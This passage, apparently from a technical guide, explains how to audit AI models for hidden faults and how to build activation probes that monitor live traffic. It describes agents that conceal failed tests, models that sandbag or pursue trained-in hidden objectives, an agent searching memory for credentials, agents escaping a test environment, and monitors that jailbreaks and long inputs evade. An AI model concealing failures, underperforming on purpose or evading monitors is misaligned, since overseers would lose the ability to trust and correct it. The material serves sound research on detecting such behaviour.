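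To test whether the agent overlooked the failure, the auditor needs a second probe that detects the failure itself. The auditor can check this probe on the 240 honest sessions, where the agent certainly registered the failure. If the probe detects the failure in nearly all of those sessions but in few of the other 60, the better explanation is that the agent overlooked it in those 60.

### Intervene to test the cause

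So far the evidence shows only that concealment signs and omissions occur together. To test whether one causes the other, the auditor steers the model by adding a vector to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v can come from an SAE feature or from contrasting pairs, and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Anthropic adds the vector at every token, sometimes in several layers. In one set of experiments, a vector used to suppress a concept could be up to about a tenth as long as a typical activation before the model's output became visibly abnormal.

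Any added vector disturbs the model somewhat, so the auditor has to compare its effect with the effects of control vectors of the same length. Anthropic made its controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. An auditor can also draw vectors at random.

When Anthropic replayed Mythos Preview's destructive actions with steering, vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. The researchers found the same pattern in sessions without steering, in the activations just before destructive actions, which makes the result more convincing than steering alone would.

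Testing a feature at only one strength can lead to the wrong conclusion. Mythos Preview once searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered doing it. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a large one made it rarer. The auditor should therefore try several strengths in both directions and read what the model writes.

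Suppose the auditor now reruns the 300 visible-failure sessions from the point just before the report:

| Change to the activations | Reports that omit the failure |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Concealment direction suppressed | 6% |
| Concealment direction strengthened | 35% |
| Ten control vectors | 17–23% |

With 300 runs, the margin of error around 20% is about 4.5 percentage points. The controls stay within it and the two steered results are well outside, which supports the hypothesis. If the control vectors had lowered the rate as much as the concealment direction did, the drop would not be evidence about concealment. The auditor should also repeat the suppression on the clean sessions. If the agent starts to report failures that never happened, the direction probably controls something broader, such as general pessimism. A null result is harder to interpret, since the auditor may have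 picked the wrong direction or layer.

Reports of internal evidence can sound causal without any such intervention. According to excerpts quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link an internal state to a concrete choice by the model, and 43% of transcripts reached that score for evaluation awareness. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Measuring that effect would require reruns that suppress the awareness, or matched scenarios that differ in how much they resemble a test, because a judge can't measure it by reading the transcripts.

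### Confirm the result in behaviour

Customers will use the unsteered model, so the auditor also has to test the prediction on it, with new tasks. Suppose the auditor prepares 900 tasks, each with a visible failure, and splits them into three groups. In the first group, the instructions mention that the customer automatically receives the full test log. In the second, they mention that the customer receives a list of changed files. In the third, they mention no log but stress that tests matter to the customer.

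An agent that hides failures has less reason to do so when the customer will see the log. The concealment hypothesis gains support if omissions fall to 8% in the first group and stay near 20% in the other two. If they fall as much in the third group, the mention of tests may have drawn the agent's attention to them, which would suggest that the omissions were accidental. No drop in any group would count against concealment, though an agent that acts from habit might not respond to the change.

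The auditor should also check whether reading the activations improved the audit. Anthropic gave models a transcript and asked them to judge a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The models with tools for reading activations did no better than one that saw only the transcript. In the coding agent's audit, someone without access to the internals could try to sort the 60 omissions into oversight, judgement and concealment, and the auditor could compare the results with those obtained using the internals.

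If the audit confirms concealment, the developer needs to find out where it came from. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the original pretrained model and the finished model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or act destructively. Anthropic had difficulty tracing these changes to particular internal features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. A simple text search of the training data sometimes worked better and found examples that had rewarded the behaviour. The coding agent's developer could search for training tasks that rewarded reporting success regardless of the test log, correct them, retrain the agent and audit the new checkpoint.

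### Report what was not tested

The auditor's report should name the checkpoint it covers, because results from one version may not hold for another. Anthropic analyzed the internals of various early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the results may not represent the final model. The results in the Mythos 5.1 card come from the final version unless otherwise noted.

The report also has to separate rates in constructed scenarios from rates in real use. The agent omitted 20% of visible failures, but every constructed session contained a failure it could not fix. If 2% of real tasks contain such a failure, the agent would be expected to omit one in 0.4% of all tasks, or 4,000 of the company's million tasks a day. The company has to get the 2% figure from its logs, since the audit did not measure it.

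The auditor should list every feature, direction and strength they tried, including those that showed nothing, so that readers can judge how likely it is that a result arose by chance. They should also report the audit's gaps, which for the coding agent might be sessions longer than an hour, instructions in languages other than English, and concealment of anything other than test results. The card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on possible blind spots in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit.

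If the results go against the hypothesis, the auditor should report them just as narrowly, for example as "We found no sign of concealment in 300 tasks with a visible failure, using one SAE and one probe." Another auditor can check that finding. Writing "The agent reports its tests honestly" would go beyond what the auditor tested.

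## How often audits succeed and what they cost

An auditor can follow every step above and still miss the fault. Audits of ordinary models can't show how often this happens, because nobody has a full list of a model's faults to check the auditor's report against. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

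Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding replies that score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate them. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this aim.

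Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to reward-model errors and list those errors. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had none, failed. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the failed team also had only API access, so it could send the model text and read the replies but could not inspect the weights. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the data. Anthropic credits the data, because a team that had found the invented documents could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for it.

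The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active SAE features, and found one that led to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well. The SAE did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe in which the model had included chocolate. Searching the data for that recipe only turned up more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

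Three of the four teams succeeded. Even if all four had had the same access, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison and adds that a real model's fault may not trace back to one small set of documents.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the same audit can run many times. Its 56 test models cover 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. One model flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another fakes solutions to impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents about it. All of them were then trained not to confess, using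 either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

The agent, which runs on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a test model and then submits ten guesses. The audit counts as a success if any guess is right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, in batches | 58.0% |
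| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. The techniques were the same, so the gain came from having many good prompts.

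The top three tools need only text. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter activations, including SAEs and two kinds of steering. With the milder training, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

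How a model acquired its behaviour affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, whose models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model cannot know which group the model resembles.

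Results for single behaviours could differ widely from these averages. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific laws. Ordinary chat revealed this in one of 16 runs, and adding an SAE raised that to eight. Two of the text-only tools each revealed it in 15.

The percentages also reflect the agent's skill, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never used it. With the model that faked coding solutions, the SAE produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

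Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the auditing agent would report a problem in a harmless model.

### A game with harmless models in it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute that included harmless models as well as sandbagging ones. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five models for the game. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. They did this by imitating a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look genuine. The other three were harmless but looked suspicious. One overused double negatives, one switched languages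 in the middle of its reasoning, and one was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, which made its scores look poor for its size.

A blue team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and judged only Cedar, which was not harmless, fit to deploy. A deception probe had correctly indicated that one model was sandbagging, but it had also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

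The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the team caught it, but the final tally was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time before trying this on the task where Oak underperformed, though a later analysis suggests it would have worked. The same training also improved some harmless models, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove sandbagging.

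The red team built these models to fool auditors, so a fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. One blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, are also too few to estimate the detection rate.

### Planted and natural faults

Planting a behaviour can change a model in other ways, and these side effects influence how well an audit tool appears to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compare two test models that showed their planted behaviour equally often, in about 71% of cases. One of them could no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself. Across 19 such models, a simple tool that decodes middle-layer activations into words recovered the behaviour better in models that had kept their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damaged test models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. To limit the damage,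 the study blends the weights W of the altered model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

Lowering q from 1 towards 0 makes the test model more natural but also weakens the planted behaviour.

Tests on planted behaviours can also overstate how well a tool works. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an auditor can look for. A fault that arises naturally may leave no such trace. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies. The names had misled the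 model, but they were part of the prompt, so an auditor would not have found it odd to see them in the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested many such cases and found that none of three tools (an SAE, a verbalizer and a model trained to answer questions about activations) helped a strong model predict the effect of prompt edits. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the verbalizer's output stated that the prompt text caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

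Published successes of the verbalizer have been re-examined, including the case of Claude answering English questions in other languages. In each, a Claude model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without any activations. This weakens the claim that auditors needed the verbalizer to form the right hypothesis.

The experiment did not allow steering, because changing the activations is close to running the edited prompt and seeing the answer. It also covered only behaviours caused by something editable in the prompt. A hidden aim is in the weights, so in that respect it is more like a planted behaviour than like Gemma's mistake. The result is therefore a reason for caution about internal tools in general, but weaker evidence about their use against hidden aims.

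### How far a clean audit should move a reader

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the coding agent has a hidden harmful aim, and then an audit finds nothing. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(bad | clean) = P(bad) · (1 − d) / [P(bad) · (1 − d) + P(good) · (1 − f)]

Here d is the audit's detection rate, the share of bad models it flags, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of good models it flags. This first example assumes that f is zero. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are bad and 900 are good. An audit that catches 30% of the bad models passes the other 70 along with the 900 good ones, so a model that passes has a 70/970 chance of being bad, or 7.2%. An audit that catches 90% passes only 10 bad models, and the chance falls to 10/910, or 1.1%.

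| Chance of a hidden aim before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 30% | After a clean audit that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

False alarms make a clean result less informative. If the weaker audit also flags 30% of good models, it passes 70 bad models and 630 good ones, so 10% of the models that pass are bad, the same share as before the audit.

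Repeating a weak audit helps only if the repeats are independent. Seven independent audits that each catch 30% of bad models would together miss 0.7⁷, or about 8%, slightly fewer than the 10% missed by one audit that catches 90%. But auditors who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. One AuditBench model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find this behavior.

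Nobody has measured d for hidden aims that arise naturally, which is the main reason to treat a clean alignment assessment as weak evidence. The AuditBench figures are a poor substitute because the agent had ten guesses and every model had something to find. Even so, the figures fall well short of 90% overall. Developers also use tools that examine model internals on questions where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic used such tools to look for things like unspoken awareness of being tested, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the tools. All four researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so their account is partly a developer's own assessment. They argue for testing the tools on questions with checkable answers, because a tool that fails on those is unlikely to deserve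 trust on harder ones. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps alignment audits in practice.

A low detection rate doesn't weaken the evidence for the faults an audit does find. If the auditor catches the coding agent hiding failed tests and can reproduce the behavior, the finding is valid no matter how many other faults the audit missed.

### What an audit costs

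Skilled labour is a large part of the cost. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each, not counting the time the blue team spent preparing its methods, and most of the verdicts were wrong. An audit can take much less time when the decisive evidence is in the data and the auditor is allowed to search it, as in the 90-minute success in Anthropic's game.

Automated investigation is cheap by comparison. Karvonen and colleagues' agent ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, for $1 to $2 in API fees per behaviour, and a cheaper model completed successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. At $1 to $2 each, investigating all 60 of the coding agent's omitted test failures would cost $60 to $120, though its long sessions would raise the cost.

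Testing whether an audit method works costs far more than using it once. Comparing 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs per combination, takes 11,648 audits. Sheshadri and colleagues considered full runs too expensive for developing their tools, so they used quicker tests on 12 of the models.

Goyal and colleagues studied how far an auditor can substitute one resource for another. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how many of the audited model's layers the probe could read (access), how many queries or transcripts it received (data), and how large the probe was (compute). If two combinations of these resources give equally good audits, the auditor can use either one.

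In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, whereas more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the outputs, which an auditor can measure by collecting more of them.

The second task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With access to only the final predictions, the probe did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), however much data or compute it had. It improved when it also had access to the model's raw score and inner layers.

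In the third task, the probe judged whether replies from four open language models were lies. These are the average AUROCs, with the top-left figure worked out from the reported gain:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No inner layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One inner layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts. The relative benefit of data and layer access depended on the model. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers.

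These rates hold only for the kind of lie in the training data, where instructions told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average AUROC of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra transcripts often lowered it. An auditor who negotiates for more data of the same kind may therefore be no better at detecting unanticipated kinds of deception. The first two tasks used small classifiers trained on artificial data, so they provide little evidence of what it takes to audit a large language model. The charts for all three tasks show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than an auditor could expect.

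### What outside auditors can see

Companies resist giving outside auditors access to more than a model's inputs and outputs because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Access can be limited even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

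Some useful kinds of access fall between plain chat and full weights. The best AuditBench tools need no activations, but the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's reply or leave the chat format, which commercial APIs may not permit. The most effective method in the sandbagging game required permission to train the model. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's ordinary API, using 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. Afterwards the model also admitted to objectives it had been told to conceal. A score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct rose from 0 to 0.98. The experimenters had written those objectives into the model's instructions, so the result does not show that a model would admit to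 an aim it acquired in training.

Some developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with significant access and a larger number of more independent auditors with less access. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report should check whether the evaluator could examine activations and train the model, and whether the developer could edit the report before publication.

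## How to build a probe for live traffic

A probe needs the activations of every request, so normally only the company that runs a model can build one for live use. Suppose the coding agent's company wants to be alerted whenever the agent searches for passwords it isn't allowed to use. Its engineers have to label examples, choose a layer, fit a formula, and combine the scores of thousands of tokens into one score for the request.

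### Pick a property that people can label

When an agent searches for passwords, an engineer can check the record to see which files it opened and whether its instructions allowed that. A second engineer would probably choose the same label. Deception is much harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind consider the lack of trustworthy examples the main obstacle to research on detecting deception.

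They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do, and a transcript often doesn't establish either. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

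The same doubt can arise with a language model. Smith and colleagues discuss one that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may only have learned to write harsher summaries of some applicants, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag it.

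Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. The model may treat this as an instruction to play a character, and a probe trained on the examples could then detect role-play rather than deception. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may be honest in that context.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by labeling statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent, taking labels from its written reasoning, training deception into a test model, or collecting cases from real use. They can also train a detector on simple cases and hope it works on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think these approaches may help but that none is enough alone. In 2025 they considered labels from written reasoning sound for the models of the time, but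 warned that this might not last.

For the coding agent, engineers can check the label "left a failed test out of the report" against the log. Before they can check the label "deceived the customer", an auditor has to vary the situation to find out why the agent left the test out.

### Collect examples that rule out shortcuts

The engineers need hard negatives, harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, to keep the probe from simply detecting the word "password". For the coding agent, these could be sessions where it builds a password-reset page or opens a credentials file that the customer told it to use.

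Real harmful cases are usually too rare to train on, so engineers have a language model write examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for probes that detect conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied on a few telltale words. So they had it invent situations, then write requests for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

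The finished probe still relied on some shortcuts. It flagged a harmless question about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss harmful requests phrased in ethical-sounding language, such as one for "responsible money laundering". Adding real labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would run helped a lot, and as few as 32 improved its accuracy. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real conversations.

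### Choose a layer and fit the formula

Engineers can collect the activations by replay. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on replayed activations performed almost identically to monitors trained on activations saved during the original run. For probes that read a single layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the activations on disk so engineers can try many designs without rerunning the model.

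Engineers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. They split the training examples into five parts, train a probe on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test once and average the results. They do this for every candidate layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, which they had picked based on an earlier run. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a search that also covers the token position to read. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, avoids choosing a single layer by training one probe per layer and averaging those with a training loss below 0.6 (guessing on balanced data gives 0.69).

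Copying probe settings from one model to another is risky. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with probes that read the last token of the prompt. The probes worked best in the middle or late layers of five models, but in Nemotron3-49B they worked only in the first few layers and were close to guessing in the rest, so the study also averaged the score over all tokens for that model.

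To fit a linear probe, the engineers look for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖², with p = σ(w · x + b)

The label y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The first term is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 8,000 weights could fit the quirks of a few thousand examples. Engineers usually choose λ by trying several powers of ten.

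### Combine the token scores

The fitted probe gives every token t a score, s_t = w · x_t + b, where a positive score points towards harm. Requests vary in length, so the engineers also need a rule for combining n token scores into one. The simplest is the mean:

score = (1/n) Σ s_t

A moving-average probe updates a running value E at each token, starting from zero, and reports the highest value it reaches:

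E_t = α s_t + (1 − α) E_{t−1}, score = max E_t

With α = 0.5, each new token counts as much as everything before it. An attention probe learns two vectors. One, q, determines how much each token counts, and the other, v, determines its score:

score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), with a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_j exp(q · x_j)

A maximum probe reports the highest single token score, max s_t. A rolling-mean probe averages each stretch of k neighbouring tokens and reports the highest average:

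score = max over t of (s_{t−k+1} + … + s_t)/k

Suppose harmless tokens score −2, each of the 20 tokens in a harmful passage scores +6, and the alarm threshold is zero. One request contains the passage and has 50 tokens in total. A second contains the same passage but has 10,000 tokens. A third also has 10,000 tokens and is harmless, but one stray word in it scores +3. For the attention probe, assume that the harmful tokens and the stray word each get e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of any other token. The rolling mean uses ten tokens.

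| Rule | Harmful passage in 50 tokens | Harmful passage in 10,000 tokens | One stray word in 10,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 5.9 | −0.17 | −1.93 |
| Moving average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Rolling mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.5 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

In the long request, the mean is (20 × 6 − 9,980 × 2)/10,000 = −1.98, almost the same as for a harmless request. The attention probe also misses the passage, because the 9,980 unimportant tokens together outweigh the 20 important ones. The maximum and the moving average detect the passage but raise a false alarm over the stray word. Only the rolling mean classifies all three requests correctly, but it would miss a harmful passage much shorter than the averaging window.

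McKenzie and colleagues found attention and mean probes among the best of the six kinds they tried. However, none of their inputs was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and a coding agent's sessions can be much longer.

### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect users who wanted help with cyberattacks. Their training set contained 3,175 prompts, none of them long. They set the alarm thresholds on a separate validation set of short attacks and harmless prompts unrelated to coding. In the test set, the ordinary harmless prompts were all about coding, to test the probes on unfamiliar material. No prompt appeared in more than one set.

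The test also included kinds of input missing from both other sets. The researchers placed a short request before, after or among whole code repositories to make prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also applied known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories. Multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and turn malicious over several messages, made up a small part of the training data.

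| Classifier | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
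| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The mean and attention probes failed on long attacks much as they do in the toy example. The moving average found nearly all of these attacks but also raised many false alarms. Training the attention probe on long inputs solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, so the researchers looked for designs that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

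Their rolling attention probe applies the attention formula to each stretch of ten tokens and outputs the highest result. Another new design, MultiMax, passes each activation through a small neural network, takes the maximum for each of several learned vectors, and adds up these maxima. A version with ten vectors missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless inputs. A version with 20 vectors flagged 82% of those inputs. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a design similar to MultiMax, with a weighted error of 2.53%.

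A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set, which lowered the error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. Replacing the linear mean probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

In the weighted error, a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. A probe can therefore miss 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and still have an error of 2.64%. One of the new probes has an error of 2.50% in the results table, higher than both Flash and Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperformed all the language models. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much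 as the language models. An operator can also combine the two by sending only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Many of their results are too uncertain for them to recommend one design, and they did not compare their probes with ones that read every layer. They also examined only the input to the model, so they cannot say whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. This last limitation matters for the coding agent, because an input probe would not read the command that the model is about to write. The probe could still detect a password search that has already begun, because the input to each model call includes the agent's earlier steps.

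### Why use activations when the text is available?

The input and the weights determine the activations, so a probe has no extra facts to work with. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies a general theorem, the data-processing inequality, to probes. If X is the full input, h(X) the activations that a fixed model computes from it, and Y the label, then

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h(X))

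where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect text classifier would therefore do at least as well as any probe.

The theorem assumes that nobody alters the activations. Oldfield and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by either adding a random vector to a model's activations or subtracting it. Their monitor could learn to detect which they had done, even though this could not be determined from the text.

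Real classifiers also have limited size and training data, and the theorem ignores how hard it is to extract the information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the inequality no longer holds if information is measured by what a learner can get out of limited data. A small text classifier has to learn that a request in Finnish, or in a simple cipher, asks for stolen passwords, while a probe starts from a much larger model's activations, which already encode much of the request's meaning.

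In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured this advantage in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained detectors for bioweapons requests on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. They then compared probes on a large Claude 3 model with separate text classifiers built from smaller models. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the large model, and worse than one that used 9%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

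Cunningham and colleagues also retrained only the large model's last layer as a classifier. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the large model, even though it made more errors on material like its training data. They attribute the comparable performance to the large model's better handling of unfamiliar inputs. They did not test any of these detectors against attackers who were targeting them.

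McKenzie and colleagues, also in 2025, found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B roughly matched text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a millionth of the computation. Larger language models did better. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. At those rates, the coding agent's company would catch about four of its ten harmful tasks each day and raise 10,000 false alarms a day. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes". All the models in these two studies are now old, but the 2026 Gemini results were similar, with the best probes beating the smallest language model and losing to the larger ones.

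Live activations might still have an advantage over letting the same model reread the text. Oldfield and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with monitors that predict whether a model changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Their monitors are small trainable additions to the model itself, so they are more powerful than linear probes. Some worked from the original run, and others from a new run on either the same text in a different format or a paraphrase.

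Across four models, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original run, 0.95 to 0.97 with the reformatted text and 0.87 to 0.91 with the paraphrase. The original run's AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative's. Even a simple signal, the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the model process the exact text, which a company could also do afterwards by replay. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. For other requests, the main reason to read live activations is that the model has already computed them by the time the monitor needs an answer.

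## What it costs to run probes inside a serving system

A linear probe adds almost no arithmetic to running a model. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights, an activation has 3,584 numbers, so the probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, compared with about nine billion for the model. Retrieving the activation can add far more overhead than scoring it, because the activation exists only briefly in the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model, and serving software reuses that memory as soon as it can.

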